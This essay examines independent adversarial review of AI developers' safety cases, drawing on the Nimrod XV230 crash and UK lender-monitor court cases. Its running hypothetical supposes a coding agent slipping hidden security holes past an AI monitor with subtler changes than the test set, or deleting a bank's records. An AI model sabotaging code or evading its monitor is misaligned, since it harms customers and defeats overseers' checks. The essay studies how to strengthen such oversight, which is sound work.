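# Independent adversarial review of AI safety cases written by the developers themselves

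## What a safety case is and why its authors need checking

A safety case sets out, with reasons and evidence, why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore oil platforms, usually before a major decision such as whether to license the system or start it up. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Before then, a company in the energy or petrochemical industry mostly had to show that it had followed a set of design rules. Critics objected that the rules gave a company little reason to think through everything that could go wrong with its own plant. Under a safety case, the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the company makes a convincing argument that it is safe.

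AI developers have started to borrow the idea. Some publish risk reports that describe the dangers of their models and explain why they judge those dangers acceptable. A risk report is in practice a loose safety case. Buhl and colleagues describe a sequence in which the developer writes the case, somebody reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. The people who write the case, the author team, work for the company that gains if it is accepted. Much therefore depends on the reviewer, particularly on whether the reviewer comes from outside the company and reviews the case adversarially, that is, with the aim of showing that it fails.

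### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer plans to sell a coding agent, an AI system that edits customers' software without a person approving each change. The agent might put a hidden security hole into, say, a bank's payment system. The author team's top claim is that releasing the agent creates no unacceptable risk of this. Their argument is that a second AI model, the monitor, reads every change before it takes effect and blocks the harmful ones, so a harmful change would not reach the bank even if the agent wrote one. Their evidence is a test in which the company's engineers wrote 200 harmful changes and mixed them with ordinary ones. The monitor blocked 196 of the harmful changes. The scope of the case is limited to this version of the agent and to customers who keep the monitor running.

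A defeater is a specific doubt that undermines a claim if nobody answers it. For example, the engineers wrote those 200 changes by hand, and the agent might write subtler ones, in which case a 98% success rate against the engineers' changes is a poor guide to the rate against the agent's. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) classes a doubt like this as undercutting, because it gives a reason to distrust the claim without showing it to be false. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim, as there would be if a trial customer found a hole that the monitor had let through. A reviewer can also build a whole argument for the opposite of the top claim, which Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls a countercase.

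*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. Under that method, if an investigation can neither confirm nor refute a defeater, the claim it challenges and every claim above it, including the top one, count as unsupported. The team behind the coding agent's safety case could settle their doubt by rerunning the test with changes that the agent itself wrote. They could also dismiss it, so *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that anyone who dismisses a defeater should write down why, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning.

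Small doubts also compound. Barrett and colleagues took a seven-component fragment of the cyberattack case and found that being 95% sure of the whole fragment would require being 99.3% sure of each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. At 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the whole drops to about 70%. The calculation assumes that the components are independent and that every one has to hold. A case with several separate lines of support for the same claim might do better, but a real case would also have many more than seven components.

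### The authors' stake

The team writing the coding agent's safety case has a launch date. The sales forecast depends on that date, and some promotions may too. An engineer who reports a gap in the monitor test in the last week delays many colleagues' work.

This can affect the case even if nobody lies. Barrett and colleagues use a distinction from psychology between reasoning towards an accurate judgement and reasoning towards a particular one. People who write a safety case for their own product can easily slip into reasoning towards the answer "safe". They are then open to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that fits what one already believes and to interpret information as fitting it. For instance, a team might measure a model's hacking ability with tasks that are unlikely to reveal dangerous ability. According to research cited in Hobbs (2015), *Confirmation Bias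 within Safety Case Arguments*, producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases as based on false premises, but they consider this one credible. Developers also accept the point, at least in general terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes protection against "self-confirmation" among the reasons for using outside assessors.

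The best-known critic of safety cases is probably Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she reserves the term "safety case" for an argument for why a system is safe, and she objects to this form. She wrote in her slides for *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that one can always find an argument and evidence that something is safe, whether it is or not. People who set out to prove safety will focus on whatever supports it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents her critique alongside the official inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which found the aircraft's safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool".

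Her remedy is to look for ways in which the system is unsafe. In a 2020 talk, according to an attendee's account in *All we can do is find problems* (2020), she argued that hazard analysis can find problems but can never prove that none exist, so analysts should search for hazards rather than try to confirm safety. Her slides describe assessors with no duty to defend a new American missile defence system, who looked for ways it could launch by accident and found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios every component worked as its designers intended, so the standard techniques, which mostly trace accidents to broken parts, could not have found them. Barrett and colleagues mention an outside review of a missile defence system that found the same danger, and report that someone involved partly credited the reviewers' lack of a strong bias towards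 confirming that the system was safe. The missile defence case is a single example, though, and the assessors in Leveson's account also used a new method of analysis that she had helped to create, so we cannot tell how much of the result came from the change of aim.

Leveson would rather not certify anything on the basis of a safety argument. Barrett and colleagues would keep the argument, but suggest that while the developer argues for safety as hard as it can, other people, some inside the company and some outside, try equally hard to break the argument. They compare this to a courtroom, where the biases of the defence lawyer and the prosecutor roughly cancel out. The comparison is good, but in court both sides can demand documents, and the judge works for neither of them. Someone reviewing an AI safety case may see only what the developer chooses to hand over, and the developer may also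 make the final decision.

An adversarial reviewer can also share the authors' blind spots. On a mailing list for safety engineers in 2014, Andrew Rae of the University of York suggested that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. Leveson (2014) replied that review will not help where the methods of analysis are inadequate, and that she also worried about confirmation bias among reviewers. She had just studied an air traffic control standard that a very long list of experts on both sides of the Atlantic had written and vetted. Her project "easily found important missing cases" in its analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby think competent outside reviewers are a good defence against bias, but note that they mostly arrive towards the end. By then, a launch date is close and changes are expensive.

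### Four kinds of outside work

The term "outside review" refers to several quite different services, and a developer that has paid for one can easily give the impression that it paid for another.

The most modest kind of review checks whether the company followed its own policy. Most large AI developers have a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities in a model would count as dangerous and what the company will do about them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outsider could check compliance with such a framework. For the coding agent, the reviewer would confirm that the company ran the monitor test its policy calls for and that the right manager signed the result. A separate adequacy review, as the paper calls it, would judge whether the test was any good. In the least demanding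 compliance review the paper sketches, one of the Big Four accounting firms looks at material such as public documents and organisation charts, and the company then announces that a review took place.

A reviewer can instead check the developer's methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this "confirmation" in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The assessor re-runs the developer's tests or examines whether they measure what they are meant to measure. At this stage, the assessor should ask whether handwritten changes are a fair substitute for the agent's own. Reviewing a test's design on paper will miss mistakes that only appear when the test runs, but it is sometimes the only practical option. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it tried to train the model into the most dangerous version it could. It asked outside assessors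 to review that work but not repeat it, because few organisations beyond the big AI labs have the equipment. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

Running separate tests is another kind of check. The Frontier Model Forum puts it under "robustness", where assessors choose their own methods or attack the safeguards as a criminal might. An outside team could tell the coding agent to write harmful changes and count how many get past the monitor. The Forum calls such attacks "adversarial testing", but they target the product, not the safety case as adversarial review does. A team could spend a month trying to fool the monitor without asking whether customers will keep it running, which the whole case depends on.

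The remaining kind of work is to attack the argument as a whole. The closest match in the Forum's scheme is "holistic review", in which assessors follow the reasoning from the test results to the decision to deploy. They look for unstated assumptions, selective use of data, and places where the authors treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. But the Forum places holistic review under confirmation and describes reviewer and developer as exploring the issues together. It also concedes that these reviewers work from documents, which describe how the safeguards should operate, not necessarily how they do. An adversarial reviewer of the coding agent would want to go further and use the company's compliance records, the flaws in its test and the results of fresh tests to build a counter-case that the agent is not safe to sell.

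### Finding a fault and reporting it

Any of this work is useful only if the reviewer finds the fault and then says so. Research on financial audit divides the quality of an audit along the same line, and the two parts multiply:

*chance that the review exposes a fault = chance of finding it × chance of reporting it once found*

If a reviewer finds a serious fault 80% of the time and reports half of what they find, the review has a 40% chance of exposing the fault. Out of a hundred safety cases with one serious fault each, the reviewer would on average miss twenty faults, report forty, and find another forty without telling the public.

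A reviewer's chance of finding a flaw depends mostly on their access and skill. Someone who can interview staff, read the test logs and run the agent will find more than someone with a forty-page summary. Homewood and colleagues cite research that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from their own senior managers. Whether the reviewer reports a flaw depends more on who appointed them, who pays them, and what the consequences of staying silent could be. OpenAI, for example, offers payment to all its outside assessors and never makes it depend on the result, which removes the most direct financial pressure to give a favourable review. An assessor that hopes for work on the next model may still soften its criticism, and OpenAI's contracts also give the company the right to approve what assessors publish.

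With these figures, better access alone cannot raise the score much. A reviewer who found every fault but reported only half of them would score 0.5. Raising the reporting rate to 0.9 while the finding rate stays at 0.8 would bring the score to 0.72. A higher score makes a clean report more reassuring. Suppose three in ten safety cases have a serious fault and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. A clean report from a reviewer who scores 0.4 lowers the chance of a serious fault from 30% to about 20%, while one from a reviewer who scores 0.72 lowers it to about 11%.

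The split is a simplification. A small fee buys few hours, so pay affects what a reviewer finds as well as what they report, and a reviewer who expects the developer to cut the awkward paragraphs has less reason to go looking for them. Nor does either number cover what happens after the report, when the developer may read it and release the system anyway. Six questions about any review, in AI or elsewhere, bring most of this out:

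1. Who appoints the reviewer? A developer with a free choice can choose someone lenient.
2. Who pays, and does the reviewer need more work from them?
3. What does the reviewer see: a summary, the full evidence, the staff, the system itself?
4. Who controls publication, and can they remove a finding or only a trade secret?
5. Who can stop the deployment if the reviewer finds a serious fault?
6. Who is liable if the reviewer misses the fault, or finds it and keeps quiet?

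## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case approved by an adviser who had not tested it

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006 one of them, XV230, refuelled in mid-air and headed for its area of operations over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes after the refuelling, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew had warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. They turned towards Kandahar and sent a mayday call. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards a Harrier pilot above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. All fourteen people on board died.

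Fuel had reached the cross-feed duct, a pipe full of very hot air, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. An RAF board of inquiry identified the probable physical cause. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister with long experience of aviation cases, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the danger to design decisions made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989, and concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during the refuelling. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, it is at least as likely as not that no component failed.

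The Nimrod already had a safety case, and an independent adviser had signed it off. Haddon-Cave thought a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft. He called the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish" in the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

### Writing the case

Regulations of September 2002 made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ran from 2001 to 2005 and, according to Aerossurance, cost £400,000. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. It was the successor to the companies that had designed and modified the aircraft, so it was looking for faults in its own predecessors' designs. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the Ministry of Defence office that looked after the fleet, carried out the third phase. QinetiQ, a privatised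 defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

Nearly everyone involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They thought the safety case only had to document what they already knew, and the work became a form-filling exercise. But the thirty-year record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989 and the RAF had used the fleet much more heavily from the late 1990s.

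The people who knew the aircraft best did not help to write its safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, said that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, had contributed to the case and that very few there knew it existed. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists errors in the case about the area where the fire broke out, most of which a mechanic would have caught if consulted.

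| What the authors wrote | The aircraft itself | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area | The area had neither | A look inside the aircraft |
| The cross-feed duct is in use only when the engines start | It was routinely in use throughout flight, to supply an extra air-conditioning system | A question to the crew |
| Insulation keeps the outside of the hot ducting cooler than the air within | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition | An inspection of the ducting |
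| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 | The maintenance records |

The leak figure is far too low. If that rate covered all the couplings on an aircraft, thirty leaks a year would take thirty million flying hours, or about 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. The claim about fire suppression probably did the most harm, because a reader who believed it had less reason to worry about the other claims. The manual makes a similar point.

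A harder omission to spot involved a valve just ahead of the duct's compartment, which could expel fuel during refuelling. The fuel could then run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through the joints. This had happened in service, but to find it on paper, somebody had to ask where escaped fuel might go. Leveson recommends this kind of search for hazards in place of arguments for safety.

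### The handover

When BAE finished its two phases, it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" (unresolved) and 30% "Unclassified" (without a risk rating), according to the Review's summary. The Military Aviation Authority gives the second figure as "over 30%". A hazard could be in both groups, as was H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct. For many of the unresolved hazards, BAE only vaguely recommended further work.

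BAE presented the results to the project team and QinetiQ at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's representatives gave the misleading impression that they had properly completed the task, and that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. In his 2017 speech, he said the handover and sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

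The project team was in a poor position to notice. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of managing the work, with too little supervision, and nobody on the team read BAE's reports carefully. It had also failed to properly appoint an Independent Safety Advisor to audit the case. In Haddon-Cave's view, pressures from higher up went some way to explaining these failures without excusing them. His chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes a ministry preoccupied with reorganisation and with cutting the cost of its logistics by 20%. A former senior RAF officer recalled that ambitious people had once needed to master airworthiness, but that by 2004 they needed to master their budgets. The team's leader, George Baber, told Haddon-Cave that he had at times felt "abandoned" by his superiors.

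QinetiQ could have made up for this. It sent someone who had not been properly briefed to the critical meeting, and its representatives asked no intelligent questions there. It never checked whether BAE had rated the risks sensibly or included evidence that they had been reduced. QinetiQ signed off the work "without even having read any of the BAE Systems Reports". The summary places this sign-off after the meetings, so QinetiQ's staff apparently had time to read the reports.

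QinetiQ seems to have signed for several reasons. It never clarified its role, so its staff could attend meetings and sign papers without anyone settling whether they were supposed to check the engineering. They shared the general belief that the aircraft was safe, and BAE's presentation falsely reassured them. Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". He accused BAE, not QinetiQ, of concealment.

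After the sign-off, the project team reviewed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable". A last warning came in November 2004, when the duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured. Haddon-Cave wrote that this should have been a "wake up call".

### Who failed to find the danger, and who failed to report it

QinetiQ failed at detection. It read none of the reports, so it had almost no chance of finding a fault in them, and nobody can tell whether it would have reported one. BAE also failed at detection, because it never properly assessed H73 and missed the route from the valve to the duct. At the handover, BAE failed at reporting too. It knew it had left a large part of the work undone and kept the scale of this from its customer.

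Reviewers are usually expected both to find problems and to report them. In the Nimrod case, the safety case's author did not report the problems, and QinetiQ relied on the author's presentation, so it missed whatever the presentation left out. Reading the reports would probably have been enough to correct that, since they included the open and unclassified hazards. But someone had to compare the reports with an aircraft to discover that the fire suppression system did not exist.

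A review in which the reviewer checks nothing can leave people worse off than no review. In the earlier example, three safety cases in ten have a serious fault, and a clean report from such a reviewer leaves the chance of a fault at 30%. Someone who believes the reviewer exposes 72% of faults will put the chance at about 11%, and may cancel other checks as a result. The Nimrod project team behaved rather like this, and Haddon-Cave said it had "outsourced its thinking".

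### What the companies and the ministry did afterwards

BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), issued the day after the Review came out, admits "a number of failings" in how the company applied its internal procedures, accepts full responsibility for them and apologises unreservedly. It does not answer the charge that BAE deliberately withheld the number of unresolved hazards. BAE also told reporters that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That is partly fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared and Haddon-Cave himself ranked three possible sources of the fuel. But he had no doubt about what ignited it, and the safety case was wrong about the duct wherever the fuel came from. News Sniffer's *RAF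 Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, an archived press report, quotes his description of BAE during the inquiry as "a company in denial".

QinetiQ at first said only that it would study the report and learn from it. It then appointed Sir Robert Nelson, a former High Court judge, to oversee its investigation of the criticisms. He was to assess how serious they were and how the company could make its safety work independent and effective. GovConWire (2010) reported in April that QinetiQ had created the post of Group Safety Director on his recommendation.

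The Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised for the ministry's mistakes. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement issued that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. (Aerossurance counts 90 in all.) He wanted the ministry to keep using safety cases but stop handing the work to industry. The armed services and their regulator should write and maintain the cases themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and service the aircraft, and should call them "Risk Cases" so that nobody started by assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and complained that consultants padded safety cases to justify their invoices.

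This advice called for involving air and ground crews partly because they had the greatest personal interest in a safe aircraft. That reason applies less to AI developers, who mostly write their own safety cases already. Their staff may know their system just as well as the crews knew the aircraft, but much of the risk falls on other people.

To provide independent checking, Haddon-Cave recommended a new airworthiness authority and an overhaul of the relationship between the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ. He had found that audits of safety cases tended to look at the process rather than the substance. In his speech he quoted a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who had already made this complaint to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Holden said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

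In *MOD announces new Air Safety Authorty* (2009), the Ministry of Defence promised a Military Aviation Authority by 5 April 2010, with an independent body inside it to audit and scrutinise air safety. The Authority started work that month, but it does not decide whether an aircraft may enter service. In *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*, Blackburn quotes the government's statement that the heads of the individual services must keep that decision, and objects that ministers seemed to have no direct accountability for another disaster.

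The reforms have not fully solved the problem. The Authority's own manual concedes that safety cases are "all too often" just stores of evidence with no argument connecting it, and the name "Risk Case" has not caught on even there. The manual also warns that organisations recognise the skill of building a safety case but often overlook the skill of challenging one, and that the system cannot work without the second.

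### Whether independence failed or testing did

The Nimrod looks at first like evidence against independent review in general, because QinetiQ approved a safety case it had not written. Its client was the ministry, whose own crews flew the aircraft. According to Hansard (2008), the record of Parliament, the government also kept a special share in QinetiQ that let it block anything likely to threaten the company's impartial advice to the ministry. When an AI developer chooses and pays its own assessor, the assessor's impartiality has weaker protection.

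QinetiQ did not carry out a review in any useful sense, which weakens this reading. Its signature is evidence about what happens when nobody reads the reports, but it is little evidence of how often an independent engineer who read them and inspected a Nimrod would have found the fire risk. The protections around QinetiQ dealt with bias, which does not appear to have been its main problem.

Two other reviews of the Nimrod did involve real investigation. In 1998 a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety examined the fleet and warned that shrinking resources and rising demands could threaten its airworthiness. Notes of a meeting about the report that September dismissed its concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus", and the team could not make anyone act on them. Haddon-Cave's own inquiry exposed the errors in the safety case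 in detail, but he had nearly two years and already knew where the fire had started. A reviewer in 2004 would have had to pick out the duct from all the other hazards.

The Nimrod example mainly counts against review without testing, but a duty to test would not have been enough by itself. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ's sign-off was contrary to the relevant regulations and standards, so rules against signing in this way already existed. Nobody enforced them at the time, and two QinetiQ managers faced significant public criticism for their part in the sign-off only in 2009, three years after the crash. The ministry's team could have asked QinetiQ which reports it had read, or why H73 was still open, and either question would probably have stopped the sign-off. A reviewer's signature is much more useful if it comes with a record of what the reviewer read, whom they questioned and which claims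 they tried to break, and if the person relying on it checks that record.

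## The lender's independent engineer: a reviewer who owes a duty to the party at risk

The Ministry of Defence asked very little of QinetiQ before relying on its signature. A lender financing a power station or a block of flats usually insists on stricter terms. It hires its own technical expert to check the borrower's claims, makes the loan conditional on the expert's report, and can sue the expert if the report is careless.

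Such terms are common in project finance, where lenders fund a company that exists for a single project. Charles River Associates' *Project finance basics for IA practitioners* (2026) describes the usual structure, in which the company owns and runs the project and investors, often including the developer, put in the rest of the money. The lenders expect the project's revenue to repay them. They cannot count on selling the physical assets, which have limited value by themselves, according to Law Business Research's *The Project Finance Law Review* (2022). Lenders may never be repaid if a toll road gets half its forecast traffic or a power station runs out of money before it opens. The forecasts and budgets come from people who want the loan, so lenders bring in consultants and lawyers before they commit.

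### From the first report to the last certificate

On large infrastructure projects, an engineering firm called the independent engineer checks the technical claims. On a block of flats, this is usually done by a surveyor called the independent monitoring surveyor, or monitor. *Lender's independent monitoring surveyor* (Davies, 2015), written for the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), the profession's British body, describes the monitor's work.

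Before the loan is made, the monitor lists the documents that the borrower must supply. The loan terms normally oblige the borrower to hand over whatever the monitor reasonably asks for. The monitor reads the documents, visits the site, raises queries and compares the projected cost per square metre with the cost of similar buildings, after adjusting for date and location. The monitor then writes an initial report, which should separate facts, other people's opinions and the monitor's own opinions. The lender usually makes a satisfactory report a condition of the loan.

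Once building starts, the lender pays out the loan in instalments called drawdowns. Each month the monitor inspects the site, checks the invoices, and estimates whether the remaining money will finish the job. If satisfied, the monitor signs a certificate, typically one page long, and the lender releases that month's money.

The lender appoints the monitor, who should owe a duty of care only to the lender. This is a legal duty to use reasonable skill, and a monitor who breaches it may have to pay damages. The borrower normally pays the monitor's fee as a development cost, but it cannot pick a lenient monitor, and the monitor's next job will come from a lender. These conditions distinguish the arrangement from the one that worries critics of AI reviews, in which a company also pays for the examination of its own claims. Davies also advises monitors to resist working for the borrower in any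 capacity, even to value the builder's work, because that would create a second, conflicting duty.

The monitor needs to find out whether the project will fail but does not set out to prove that it will, so it is not quite an adversarial reviewer. Davies describes the lender and the borrower as sharing the goal of a building finished on time and on budget, and wants the borrower to have a chance to discuss any serious risk.

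### Ridge and the flats in Liverpool

The High Court's decision in *Eiger Funding (PCC) Limited v Ridge And Partners LLP* (2026) shows how the arrangement can fail. In November 2018 Eiger, a Guernsey lender, agreed to lend £12.9 million to Signature Living, which was converting a building in Liverpool into about 122 flats. Roughly £9.8 million would pay off Signature's previous lender, leaving £3.1 million to finish the work. North Wall Capital, the investment firm that arranged the loan, therefore needed to know what finishing would cost, and asked Ridge, a firm of surveyors, to find out.

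Ridge had priced the conversion for Signature in 2015 at about £10.35 million, and Signature had used that estimate in a £10.2 million building contract with its sister company. Ridge had then monitored the work for the previous lender. A Ridge partner told North Wall, while discussing another Signature project, that there was no conflict of interest. He said that Signature was not an important client and that Ridge cared much more about its reputation with lenders, which is the incentive that is supposed to keep a monitor honest.

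By the autumn of 2018 Signature said that the whole job would cost about £7.6 million and that £3.06 million of work remained. Its breakdown was in round numbers. When one of Ridge's surveyors asked whether the figure for two new floors included the structural steel, Signature replied only that it included everything. Ridge's own estimates of the total cost were higher. Subtracting the £4.8 million of work that Ridge had already certified from each estimate gives the amount left to spend.

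| Estimate of the total cost | Total | Left to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Signature's figure, November 2018 | £7.6 million | £2.8 million |
| Ridge's own estimate, November 2018 | £8.5 million | £3.6 million |
| A higher estimate in Ridge's papers, October 2018 | £10.0 million | £5.2 million |
| Projection by another consultant, February 2020 | £9.8 million | £4.9 million |

The £10.0 million may have included work that Signature later dropped, such as external cladding. Even so, both of Ridge's estimates should have made it doubt the borrower's number.

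In its report of 9 November, Ridge gave its £8.5 million estimate and noted several costs that Signature had left out. It then wrote that Signature and the sister company had confirmed £7.6 million as "robust". It gave three different figures for the cost to complete, between £2.7 million and £3.1 million, and omitted the appendix meant to contain its own estimate. Ridge had found signs of the fault and reported some of them, but then let the borrower explain them away.

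The two sides' expert witnesses disagreed about what a competent monitor would have done. Ridge's expert would have gone through the remaining work piece by piece, while Eiger's would have compared the total with an industry database of building costs and warned that it was far too low. The judge thought either approach would have led to a warning that the job might cost substantially more than Signature claimed, but Ridge gave no such warning.

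The judge also found a conflict of interest. RICS rules barred Ridge from acting on both sides without the lender's informed written consent, which Ridge never obtained. Ridge had started from the £10.2 million contract price without telling North Wall that the price rested on Ridge's own 2015 costings, or that building costs had since risen by about 20%. The judge said Ridge was "marking their own homework". The lender's side made this worse with a loan agreement that required Ridge to confirm that the costs in a development appraisal were realistic, and defined that appraisal as one Ridge had prepared.

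The conflict's contribution is harder to judge. The judge called the Ridge partner an honest witness and did not find that anyone had lowered a figure to please Signature. Haste and deference to the borrower explain much of what went wrong, and the lender caused some of the haste. North Wall chased Ridge for a number, and its own September memo already contained the £3.1 million figure. The memo that went to Eiger's board in November was almost the same and did not mention Ridge's report. The judge still accepted that Eiger had relied on the report, partly because the loan could not go ahead without one.

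*Eiger v Ridge*, a barrister's commentary (Gopal, 2026), suggests that the judgment raises the standing of the RICS guidance because the judge measured Ridge's independence against it. RICS itself reissued the guidance in September 2025 as practice information, which sets no requirements for its members. RICS is now updating its wider guidance for the profession.

### Why Ridge owed £2.5 million and not £10.8 million

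Signature's companies went into administration in April 2020, owing Eiger £14.1 million. Eiger later recovered £3.3 million, so it lost about £10.8 million. Eiger argued that it would never have made the loan if Ridge had done its job, and the judge agreed and awarded it £2.5 million.

The gap comes from a legal principle called scope of duty. English courts developed it after the property crash of the early 1990s, when lenders sued valuers over bad loans. Suppose a valuer carelessly says a property is worth £10 million when it is worth £5 million. The lender relies on this, the market collapses, and the property sells for £2 million. The lender is £8 million short of the valuation, but the valuer pays at most £5 million, the amount of the original error. The other £3 million came from the fall in the market, which the valuer had not promised to protect anyone from. In a more recent case,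 the Supreme Court told judges to ask what risk the adviser's duty was meant to guard against, and whether the loss came from that risk.

Ridge's duty was to guard against a loan made on an unrealistic building cost. To put a price on the risk, the judge estimated that the whole project would have cost about £13.5 million at open-market prices, or 77% more than Signature's £7.6 million. He applied the same percentage to the remaining work:

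*£3.06 million × 1.77 = £5.4 million*

*£5.4 million − £2.9 million = £2.5 million*

The £2.9 million is the judge's reading of Ridge's three figures, which he called "somewhat baffling". The £5.4 million is a benchmark for what Ridge should have warned about, and nobody measured it on site. Ridge's expert objected that an average of averages gives little information about one particular building. The judge agreed that nobody should price a project that way, but thought it was a fair guide to the risk when the borrower had supplied so little detail. The consultant's 2020 projection leaves about £4.9 million to spend, which gives the judge's £5.4 million some support.

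Ridge also argued that Eiger should get nothing unless it could separate the effect of the report from everything else that had gone wrong, including bad workmanship, water damage and Covid. The judge thought this set an impossible standard. On the day it signed, Eiger had acquired a loan worth less than it believed, and he was willing to estimate the difference.

Under this rule, a reviewer's liability grows with the size of the mistake, up to the full loss. That seems fair to reviewers, and without it few firms would accept a modest fee to check a large project. But the rule also leaves the lender with most of the loss. In the coding agent example, a reviewer hired to check the monitor test might be liable for a security hole that got past the monitor, but probably not for an agent that deleted the bank's records.

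### Lenders who already knew

A lender recovers even less if it knew about the problem. In *Lloyds Bank Plc v McBains Cooper Consulting Ltd* (Court of Appeal, 2018), the bank had lent £2.625 million to turn a former bingo hall in London into a church. The bank's manager knew from the start that the loan was at least £200,000 too small. McBains, the monitor, had emailed the bank that the expected costs exceeded the loan, and got no satisfactory reply. McBains nevertheless confirmed in its first eight monthly reports that enough money remained. It later recommended payments for a third floor that the loan did not cover.

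The trial judge held McBains liable for about £415,000. The Court of Appeal cut this to £86,597. It counted only the £259,792 that the bank had paid for the third floor, because the bank would have lost the rest anyway. It also held the bank two-thirds responsible for that loss. McBains had already paid more than three times the reduced sum after an earlier adjudication.

Watts, another monitor, escaped all liability in the High Court in *Bank of Ireland & Anor v Watts Group Plc* (2017). The bank had lent £1.4 million for eleven flats in York and lost about £750,000. Its own paperwork showed the loan broke three of its four lending guidelines. The judge found no negligence by Watts and said the bank's decision to lend was in any case the true cause of the loss. The borrower belonged partly to Modus, a developer the bank regarded as a key client, and the bank feared upsetting it with too many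 questions. By the time Watts became involved, the borrower had bought the site with the bank's money and work had begun.

Watts charged £1,500 for its initial report, and the bank later paid an expert £24,000 to criticise it. The judge took Watts's fee as good evidence that the bank had bought a check of the borrower's calculations and could not expect Watts to redo them. He also decided that the expert was not independent, because most of the expert's work came from the bank, he conceded nothing, and he quoted professional guidance without the words that showed it did not apply. Reviewers can exaggerate faults when they depend on the party at risk, as well as overlook them when they depend on the author.

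These lenders had their own money at stake and still took poor care of it, so a stake in the outcome does not guarantee that anyone will read the reviewer's report and act on it. A duty to the lender also does not give the reviewer the necessary skill. FTI Consulting's *Why Lenders Need Construction Technical Advisors to Mitigate Project Risks* (2026) describes a Latin American mine where the lenders' adviser knew mining but had little experience of construction. The adviser certified budgets and schedules that nobody could have met, and the lenders lost nearly everything. FTI sells this kind of advice, so it has a reason to tell the story. Court cases are a skewed sample too. They show how the system fails but not how often, because a monitor who stops a bad loan leaves nothing to sue over.

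### Who may rely on the report, and for how much

A monitor can limit its exposure before starting work. Davies recommends that the initial report name its recipients and state that nobody else may rely on it. A bank that joins the loan later will usually want a reliance letter, in which the monitor accepts that the bank may also rely on the report. The letter can carry conditions. Law Insider's *Reliance and engagement letters* reproduces a loan clause in which the lenders let an agent sign such letters for them and accept any qualifications the letters contain.

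People to whom the monitor owes no duty may have a great deal at stake. In July 2018 Signature told North Wall that buyers had exchanged contracts on most of the Liverpool flats, with 75% of the price still to pay, so they had presumably paid the other quarter in advance. Ridge had been advising the lender, and under the RICS guidance a monitor should avoid taking on a duty to anyone else.

Reviewers also negotiate liability caps, which limit what they pay however bad the mistake. PwC's *Investing in Energy Transition Projects* describes builders combining an overall cap with exclusions for indirect losses. Ridge and Eiger never signed formal terms. If they had agreed a cap of £1 million, Eiger would have recovered less than a tenth of its loss. English courts can strike out an unreasonable exclusion, but the law firm Beale & Co reports a case in which a judge upheld a valuer's exclusion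 clause, partly because the claimant's solicitors had seen it and raised no objection.

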